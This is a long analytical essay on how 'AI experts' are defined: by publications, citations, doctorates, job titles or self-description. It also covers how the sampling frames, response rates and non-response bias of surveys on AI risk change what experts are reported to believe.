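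Citation counts measure how often other papers refer to someone's work. They are free to look up and, unlike authorship alone, indicate whether anyone used the result. MacroPolo nevertheless decided against them. Researchers cite survey papers heavily because they are convenient. A paper on a very narrow topic may collect citations because there is nothing else to cite, and some groups of researchers agree to cite one another. Studies based on citations also tend to give China a substantially larger share of AI research than other studies do. Citations take years to accumulate, so a high threshold favours older researchers.

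### Doctorates

Employers can confirm a doctorate with the university that granted it, and most holders mention it on their websites. A rule that requires a doctorate also has to specify whether the thesis must be about AI. Requiring an AI thesis would exclude the many AI researchers who trained in physics or mathematics, while accepting a thesis on any subject would count a historian with a doctorate as an AI researcher.

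Several leading AI researchers, including Walter Pitts, Alec Radford, Noam Shazeer and Chris Olah, never earned a doctorate. Pitts and Warren McCulloch published the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943. Radford was the first author of OpenAI's 2018 paper on the original GPT, which began the series behind ChatGPT. Shazeer and seven colleagues wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design underlying most current language models. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, has no university degree.

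Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, gives a better idea than famous exceptions do of how common it is to work in AI without the usual credentials. About half of the company's technical staff have doctorates, about half had no experience of machine learning before joining, and some never went to college. The company wrote this to encourage applicants, and technical staff include people who do little research. Even so, a rule that excluded half the technical staff of a leading lab would be a poor way to find the people who build frontier models.

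A doctorate is still useful evidence. Only about 2% of American adults have one, so a workforce in which half do is very unusual. LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that industry wants more people with doctorates, especially in computer science (Brown University, 2026). He was hiring for his own company, AMI Labs, at the time.

### Research jobs and the title "researcher"

Another test is whether a person's employer pays them to do AI research. Job titles are easy to find on LinkedIn but can mislead, and finding out what people actually do usually means asking them or getting private records.

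In bb.lv's *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026), a research team describes linking published papers to job data held by the US Census Bureau to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in business, up from 48% in 2001. Stanford HAI counted papers instead of people and attributed 68.1% of the papers to academia. The two figures cover different years, and Stanford's is worldwide, but they show how easily someone could describe AI as either a business or an academic field. Because the research team started from published papers, they missed company staff who never publish and probably understated the share in business.

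A job title can mean little. On 29 July 2025, Musk publicly objected when Aditya Gupta, who worked at xAI, advertised for an "AI engineer and researcher". Musk called the distinction a thinly disguised two-tier system and said xAI was deleting it that day. "There are only engineers," he wrote, calling "researcher" a relic of academia. Gupta then posted a correction saying that he was looking for solid engineers, as NDTV reports, but the job itself had not changed. In the same exchange, Musk still claimed that SpaceX did more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all the university labs on Earth combined.

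In a LinkedIn reply quoted in The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*, LeCun objected that a company risks "killing breakthrough innovation" if it judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria. He thought breakthroughs needed teams with a long horizon and few demands from product managers, and cited Bell Labs and Xerox PARC as examples.

Anthropic also gives its researchers and engineers a single title, "Member of Technical Staff", but for a different reason. In *Join the team*, the company says that large models have dissolved the boundary between engineering and research, and that all its papers have engineers among their authors. LeCun (2026) later acknowledged in a post on X that engineers and scientists can both be called researchers, and wrote that these are "activities, not identities".

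Musk mostly objected to a difference in status, and LeCun worried about how managers judge long-term work. Both could be right, because neither point depends on which employees do research. But after xAI dropped the title "researcher", a count based on job titles would have found no researchers there.

### Self-description

The easiest test is to ask people whether they are AI researchers. It needs no access to records and can reach people who don't publish. But the answers depend on how each person understands the term and whether they gain anything by saying yes.

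For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues recruited people through AI mailing lists in 2019 and kept anyone who either identified as an AI researcher or had published at one of five conferences, including NeurIPS. Their first survey had 98 such people. All but one had considered themselves an AI researcher at some point, and 68% reported extensive experience in AI research or development. But 22% had ever published at NeurIPS, so Ma and Yang's test would have excluded at least 78% of them.

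People also understate their role. An engineer at xAI who has taken Musk's advice would say they are not a researcher, while a student hoping for a job might claim to be one after a single project.

### Six cases

The rules overlap for most established researchers. A typical professor of machine learning would pass all of them. They diverge for people at the edges, such as these invented cases:

- An engineer without a degree trains large models at a frontier lab. The engineer has never published and doesn't use the word "researcher".
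- A hospital radiologist has a medical degree and one arXiv paper on finding tumours with AI. The radiologist's clinical papers have 3,000 citations.
- A retired professor of symbolic AI has a doctorate in the subject and 5,000 citations, but published only in print.
- A philosopher with a doctorate has a university post to study alignment, publishes in philosophy journals and has 300 citations.
- An undergraduate labelled data for a summer as an unpaid volunteer and became ninth author of a NeurIPS 2025 paper, which the team also put on arXiv.
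- An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, planned and ran some experiments and wrote a paper. Its operators posted the paper on arXiv under their own names.

In the table, a doctorate means a research doctorate in any subject, so the radiologist's medical degree does not count. A research job means a current paid post that is mainly AI research, whatever its title.

| Case | Author at NeurIPS 2025 | AI paper on arXiv | Doctorate | Research job | Calls self an AI researcher | At least 1,000 citations |
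|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Radiologist | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Retired professor | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Philosopher | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undergraduate | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI agent | No | No | No | No | Depends on the prompt | No |

Only the undergraduate would count as elite talent under the conference rule. The engineer probably knows more than anyone else in the table about how companies train the leading models, but passes only one test, and would fail that if it went by job title. The radiologist passes the citation test with papers that have nothing to do with AI.

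Combining the rules does not solve the problem. Requiring any two would admit everyone except the engineer and the AI agent. Requiring both a doctorate and a research job would leave only the philosopher. A better approach is to start from the question being asked. The engineer is a good person to ask about training runs, and the radiologist about whether a hospital could use a tumour detector safely. The undergraduate may well become an expert, but one summer of labelling isn't much evidence of expertise.

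### When AI writes the paper

The AI agent's operators did not name it on the paper, so it fails the publication tests. The operators themselves pass the arXiv test, even though they may not understand the paper.

Authorship used to be fairly good evidence of understanding because it was hard to write a passable paper without understanding the subject. AI weakens that evidence, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that 20 out of 100 students understand a subject well. Without AI, 10 of those 20 write an acceptable paper, as do two of the other 80, so 10 of the 12 authors, or 83%, understand the subject. With AI, 18 of the 20 write one, as do 24 of the other 80, so only 18 of the 42 authors, or 43%, understand it. More good students have published, but an outsider can infer much less from authorship.

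The growth in submissions to arXiv fits this concern. The server received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The artificial intelligence section grew the most, more than sixfold in two years, according to The Insider. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how quickly anyone could produce independent papers, and that AI tools had put that limit in doubt. From 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

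The cap slows down the most prolific submitters, but it can't show whether they understand their work. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get round the cap by taking turns to upload. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. The cap is still of some use, because a fairly small share of authors sends in many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, as Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said, according to The Insider.

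In May, Dietterich had already announced that authors who submit AI output to arXiv without checking it, for instance with invented references, face a one-year ban. According to ETV Bharat, he reminded them that everyone who signs a paper is fully responsible for its contents, however they produced them. This gives authors a reason to check their references, but they can do that without understanding the paper's argument.

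STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, asked authors to show that they understand their papers. Each submission to the 2027 conference must include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee also limited each author to five submissions and made submissions public under their authors' names, but it allowed authors and reviewers to use AI.

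The video is closer to Collins's imitation game than to a publication count because it tests whether someone can talk about the work. It is a weaker test than his, since nobody asks the speaker questions and an AI could write the script. It also covers only one author, so a paper's ninth author could still go untested. But a referee can see whether the speaker struggles to explain the main idea, which the paper would not have shown.

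People also disagree about whether an AI can be an author. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that it can't, because nobody can hold it morally responsible for what it contributed. Pennock also rejects calling such systems scientists, and wants the humans who use them to supervise them, disclose what the systems did and answer questions about the results. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that Anthropic nevertheless lists its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company.

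Pennock is right that someone has to answer for mistakes, and a model cannot lose its job or its reputation over a false result. But a paper that lists only humans can credit them with ideas they never had, which makes it worse evidence of what they know. Naming a responsible human and separately stating what the AI did would address both sides' concerns if authors were honest about it, but past practice is discouraging. HKUST Library describes findings reported in August 2025 that up to 22% of the computer-science papers studied showed signs of AI writing, while a manual check of 200 papers found that only 1% disclosed it.

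## How the choice of sample changes what AI experts are said to think

Anyone who surveys AI experts has to turn a rule about who counts into a sampling frame, the list from which they choose people to invite. People on different lists may hold different opinions. But two surveys can also seem to disagree because their questions differed, and it is easy to mistake one cause for the other. A public quarrel in 2016 involved differences in both the sample and the questions.

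### The 2016 dispute

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom cited the results in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

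| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

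All four groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain why one average was four times another. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and they thought this explained the higher response rates there. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, which raised the overall average to 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would give an average of about 12%.

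Some people refused on principle to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, called it biased and a waste of time. To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and all expected human-level machines sooner than the average for their group. Three replies are too few to show anything, and someone as hostile as Dreyfus would presumably have refused again.

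Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that Bostrom's figures reflected what leading researchers thought. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", as Bostrom defined it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, or 41%. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

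Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about any threat. He had inferred their views from their estimates of when superintelligence would arrive, on the grounds that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell, one of the fellows, had answered "more than 25 years" but thought the risk was serious. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

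Dafoe and Russell were right that a question about dates could not support Etzioni's headline. But Etzioni had good reason to want a different sample, since many of the earlier answers had come from AGI enthusiasts, and his response rate was higher than the 29% that Müller and Bostrom got from the most-cited authors. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited authors gave at least a 15% chance to a bad outcome, but that result came from only 29 people and combined existential catastrophe with outcomes that were merely bad on balance.

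Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his poll had contributed unique data. It had, though the data hardly contradicted Bostrom's. In Bostrom's survey, the most-cited authors' median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2050, which was also more than 25 years away.

### Five later surveys

Later surveys have used larger samples and asked a wider range of questions. The best known is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, which has run a similar survey several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal.

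For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London instead drew their sample from arXiv, inviting a random selection of people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories since 2020. They wanted to know whether public debate, which they saw as dominated by a few powerful voices, matched researchers' own concerns.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) took its experts from a list of authors and speakers at 21 conferences, keeping only those living in the United States. AAAI surveyed its own community about questions it felt were poorly represented in public, and received 475 responses. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, polled their attendees.

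| Survey | Sampling frame | Size | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, fielded 2023, published 2025 | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, fielded 2024, published 2026 | Authors of AI-related arXiv papers, 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% or 4.3%, depending on who counts | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk; 10.6% named malicious use |
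| Pew Research Center, fielded 2024, published 2025 | US-based authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | About 13% | Several questions on AI's effects and regulation | Experts were far more positive than the public, but similar shares wanted more regulation |
| AAAI | AAAI members | 475 | – | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | People attending the Summit on Existential Security | 59 who let the organisers publish their answers | – | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25%, mean 34% |

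Only the AI Impacts and summit surveys used nearly the same question with different groups. Their medians were 5% and 25% respectively, which is about the gap one would expect from how the participants were selected. AI Impacts contacted people who had published a paper on any AI topic, whereas the summit was for people who work on existential risk, most of whom presumably chose that work because they thought the risk was high. The lowest answer anyone at the summit gave was 5%, the same as the AI Impacts median. The summit figure is a useful measure of what people in that movement believe, but calling it the view of "AI experts" would be misleading.

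Pew's list is the broadest. It includes NeurIPS and two conferences on AI ethics, but also trade events such as the AI & Big Data Expo, so its experts range from mathematicians to people who sell software. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, the researcher Brian Kennedy said the results represent only the experts who responded. Pew can adjust a survey of American adults to match the census, but there is no comparable count of AI experts. The same caution applies to the other four surveys.

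The AAAI result is compatible with a London study by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Someone can consistently believe that AGI will come one day and that reaching it will take more than scaling up the methods of the time.

Except for the summit results, all of these findings date from 2024 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them yet, so its latest published results are from the 2023 survey.

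### A 5% risk that is nobody's main worry

The 5% from AI Impacts and the 3% from London measure different things. The 5% is a median probability, so half of the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. The 3% is the share of people who put existential risk ahead of every other worry. People who fear AI catastrophe like to quote the 5%, while those who think the fear is exaggerated can quote the 3%, which O'Donovan and colleagues call a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

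One person can fit both results. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, probably decades from now, and is certain that people are already using it to fake videos of politicians. If the London team asks for one worry, the researcher may well name the videos, and so would count towards the 5% median in one survey and the 97% who named something else in the other.

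AI Impacts' own respondents answered similarly. Grace and colleagues asked about half of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. If AI Impacts had asked for a single top worry, it too would probably have found that only a small share named extinction.

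Respondents to the summit survey thought the risk was high, but they leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Of the 59, 43 wanted more spent on preventing people from seizing power with AI's help. They were asked how to change the existing allocation, so someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think that work on preventing it already received enough resources.

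Many respondents had probably not thought through what a 5% chance of killing eight billion people means. It amounts to 400 million deaths on average, and someone who really believed that figure might be expected to worry about little else. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of machines smarter than people. The survey answers are therefore better evidence that a typical researcher would not rule out catastrophe than that 5% is a considered estimate.

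"A 5% chance of extinction" also oversimplifies the result, because AI Impacts' question covered disempowerment as well. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it was a small part.

AI Impacts asked randomly chosen groups differently worded questions about AI risk. When asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. When asked only about this happening because people failed to control advanced AI, 51% did. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. The difference is small and could be partly chance, but the more specific wording may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

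Results also vary between surveys of similar people. Grace and colleagues cite another team's 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Those researchers gave a median 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in each of AI Impacts' rounds. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Quoting only one of these figures as "what AI researchers think" would give a false impression of precision.

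### How the London team sorted the worries

The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was an open-ended question, and O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Several categories cover fears that people in AI safety would regard as closely related.

| Category | Share of answers | How the London team described it |
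|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Ensuring AI aligns with human values or control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears about AI being unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning due to automation |

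An answer of "human extinction" would go in the existential risk category, but an answer that companies are building machines they can't control might go only in alignment and control, even if the respondent wanted control in order to avoid extinction. AI Impacts, by contrast, combined extinction and severe disempowerment in a single question.

Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to 8.4%. The combined share could be lower because some answers may be in more than one category, but it must be at least 4.0%, the share of the largest. Adding advanced AI and safety would raise the upper limit to 12.0%. The overlap is probably modest, since four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and the London team reports that nearly 25% of answers were in at least one of them.

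Counted separately, existential risk ranks sixteenth on the list. Merging it with control and disempowerment could bring it close to misinformation, which had 8.8%, but malicious use and misuse could fairly be merged too, and would then be far ahead. Some answers about alignment also concerned ordinary mistakes rather than catastrophe. So "3%" is too precise, but the London team's broader conclusion holds up. Most researchers who had to choose one worry chose something that people do with AI, or something that existing AI does to people.

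About 5% of respondents who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to worry about hype, at 10% compared with 2%.

### Which response rate is right

O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, object that asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts replies that its survey is stronger in most respects. It says its response rate was 15%, compared with 4% for the London survey, though the London team gives its rate as 7.6%.

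Both London response rates, 7.6% and 4.3%, are correct. The team sent 99,516 invitations, and 7,595 people started the survey. The 7.6% rate uses a standard formula that counts partly completed surveys as responses. Of those who started, 5,318 finished, and the team kept the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box, which is 4.3% of the people invited.

AI Impacts' comparison is still a little unfair, because its own 15% response rate counts people who answered only some of the questions and leaves out email addresses that did not work. Its published counts allow a closer comparison, in which both surveys' response rates are calculated from all the emails sent.

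| Stage | AI Impacts | London |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts did better at every stage, by a factor of two to just over three. Payment probably explains much of the difference. AI Impacts offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a trial in which people offered payment responded much more often. The London team paid nothing. Pew Research Center also started without payment, but added a $25 gift card after getting very few responses.

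More than 80% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. A higher response rate limits how wrong a survey can be, but it does not show whether those who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

### How much the missing answers could matter

Non-response bias is the error that occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. Its size depends on how much more willing people with one view are to answer than people with another.

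Suppose that 40% of respondents are worried about AI catastrophe, close to the 38% in AI Impacts' survey who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If worried people were *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else, then each unworried respondent stands for *k* times as many invited people as each worried one. The true share of worried people is therefore

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*k*).

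The table shows what this means for a survey with an overall response rate of 15%.

| *k* | Response rate among the worried | Response rate among everyone else | True share who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 19.5% | 13% | 31% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% |

If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer a survey (*k* = 3), the survey would more than double their apparent share. Even then, nearly one in five researchers would actually give serious weight to catastrophe, which is too many to call a fringe. If worried researchers were less likely to answer, perhaps because they were busy working on the problem, the survey would understate their share.

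Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the threefold example in a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* but thought such a large effect was implausible. The invitation was about AI progress, and he saw no obvious reason for opinions about risk to affect people's willingness to respond so strongly. Judging by differences in response between groups such as senior and junior authors, he guessed that the true share could be about 30% or 50% rather than 40%. These figures match the rows for 1.5 and 2/3.

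The median of 5% is less robust to response bias than the share of worried people. When AI Impacts asked about the overall effects of advanced AI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If those people were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, they would make up slightly less than half of all invited researchers, and the true median would be below 5%. It might still be 3% or 4%, but a headline reporting 5% would be wrong. So it matters whether AI Impacts can rule out even a fairly modest bias.

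### AI Impacts' evidence that the bias is small

AI Impacts argues that interest in risk did not greatly affect who responded to its survey, partly because the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Pew, by contrast, rewrote its invitations to emphasise the topic, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in it. AI Impacts' emails did link to its earlier surveys and name some of its staff, so recipients who looked these up could have guessed that the survey would cover risk. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response, though she calls this an informal trial, not a careful experiment.

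Of the 2,778 respondents, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. If many researchers objected strongly to questions about extinction, we would expect more of them to have quit when they reached one.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. This worst case is unlikely, because extinction first came up on the third page and many of these people had probably left by then.

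AI Impacts relies most on evidence from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. Among those who reported giving little or very little thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as the headline figure. People who have barely considered a risk are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of alarm about that risk. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%, but removing them would not change the headline figure.

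This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not create the result. It is weaker evidence that the result was unaffected by sceptics who chose not to take part, because leaving out the most concerned respondents does not add the views of people who never responded. AI Impacts knows of a few such sceptics and thinks there are not many. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision, and only 12 of the tens of thousands of people invited used it. Two of the 12 said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from research of this kind.

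### The critics' case

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* identifies one of the sceptics missing from the sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part, much as Dreyfus had done a decade earlier. He objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear catastrophe. Some asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which some AI researchers don't accept. Dietterich also doubted that respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers.

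Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His answers remain in the data, so the high completion rate does not show that respondents approved of the questions.

The assumption about future machines matters less than Dietterich suggests. AI Impacts told respondents to assume such machines would exist when it asked about their long-run effects and how fast technology would advance after they arrived. Its separate questions on extinction referred to "future AI advances" or to future advanced AI systems without that assumption, and the answers were similar or slightly higher. His point about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely agrees with it. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates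 but considers them useful because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey disproves that.

Critics also distrust the survey's sponsors, which include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI were uneasy about effective altruists setting the field's agenda. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. She adds in the FAQ that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder. Funders could still influence which questions get asked, but so could critics who design a survey to correct the influence of AI safety. The London team says it set out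 to test whether a few dominant voices represented the field.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for leaving the two main AI ethics conferences off its list. A higher response rate could not fix this problem with the sampling frame. Pew included both conferences, so AI Impacts could have too. But people who publish only at ethics conferences are few compared with everyone at NeurIPS, so adding them would probably have moved the median very little.

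Mitchell had ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her with more work. She suspected that other busy senior people would do the same, so those who replied would be more junior. AI Impacts had data on this.

### Who did not answer

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, so Mitchell was right about seniority.

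These gaps affect the results only if the groups hold different views, and for the most part their answers were close. In the question about overall effects, 59.0% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample. People who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or similar, twice that of people educated in Europe or North America, so inviting more of them would, if anything, have raised the result.

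Correcting for all of these differences would therefore change the headline result very little. But AI Impacts could look up where non-respondents worked, not what they thought about extinction, so it has to assume that a senior industry researcher who ignored the survey thinks much like one who answered. Dietterich, for example, would have looked like any other highly cited professor in these data.

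Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents give different answers. That would be a better test than another comparison of job titles, because it would reach people who had little wish to take part. But it would still miss staff at the frontier labs who have not published at any of the six venues, because they were never on AI Impacts' list.

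## Years of experience as a measure of expertise

People deciding how seriously to take an AI researcher often ask how long the researcher has worked in the field. Years of experience are easier to compare than publication lists, and the measure seems fair because nobody can buy or inherit experience. But the number means little unless it is clear when the count starts and which work it covers.

### Years since when, and in what

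A hypothetical researcher began a doctorate on symbolic planning in 2008, published her first paper in 2010 and started her first research job in 2013. She switched to neural networks in 2016, and since 2021 she has worked on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At the end of 2026 she has 18 years in AI counted from the doctorate, 16 from the first paper and 13 from the first job, including ten years in neural networks and five in language models. Both 18 and five are truthful figures for her experience, so an organiser introducing her to an audience can use the higher one and a critic the lower.

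Nobody can have long experience with the newest methods. The transformer dates from June 2017, so at the end of 2026 even its inventors have less than ten years' experience with it.

Researchers who study AI experts use different thresholds for expertise. For *AI Education in a Mirror*, Akgun and Hosseini (2025) interviewed 14 AI experts about the hardest problems in their work. They required a degree in computer science or a related subject and at least ten years of relevant experience. They did not specify whether a doctorate counts towards the ten years, so someone with a five-year doctorate and a seven-year career might or might not qualify.

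O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 researchers which areas of AI reliability and security most deserved funding. They recruited people mainly through publications and set no minimum number of years. They also asked how long respondents had spent in their main area of expertise, including postgraduate study. Of the four options, five to ten years was the most common answer, followed by three to five and then more than ten. A ten-year minimum would therefore have excluded at least two-thirds of those who answered.

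### What a ten-year rule does in a growing field

Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every *D* years and nobody leaves. The people who now have more than *T* years of tenure are exactly those who were already in the field *T* years ago. Since then the field has doubled *T*/*D* times, so their share of today's researchers is

2^(−*T*/*D*).

If the field doubles every three years, it grows about tenfold in a decade, so about 10% of today's researchers would meet a ten-year requirement. The median tenure equals the doubling time, three years in this case, because half of today's researchers joined during the last doubling.

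| Field doubles every | More than 5 years | More than 10 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 years | 31% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 years | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 10 years | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 35 years | 91% | 82% | 67% |

The last row resembles an old profession growing by about 2% a year, where a rule requiring ten years of experience excludes mostly beginners. In a field that doubles every three years, the same rule excludes nine people out of ten.

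The calculation assumes that growth is steady, that newcomers arrive with no tenure, and that nobody leaves. The last assumption is plainly false. Multiplying the share by the fraction of earlier members who stayed corrects for departures. If 5% of researchers leave each year, whatever their tenure, about 60% remain after ten years. With a three-year doubling time, the share with more than ten years' tenure then falls from 10% to 6%, and median tenure falls from three years to about two and a half.

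Nobody has a reliable doubling time for AI research as a whole, but there are two rough estimates. The number of NeurIPS authors grew between 2022 and 2025 at a rate that would double it about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a ten-year rule would keep 4% of authors even if nobody left. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years. If tenure follows the pattern in the table, about a quarter of them had more than ten. NeurIPS author counts probably overstate the field's growth, since papers can gain authors and established researchers can start submitting there. The survey probably overstates tenure, since only people who had published at a leading venue were invited.

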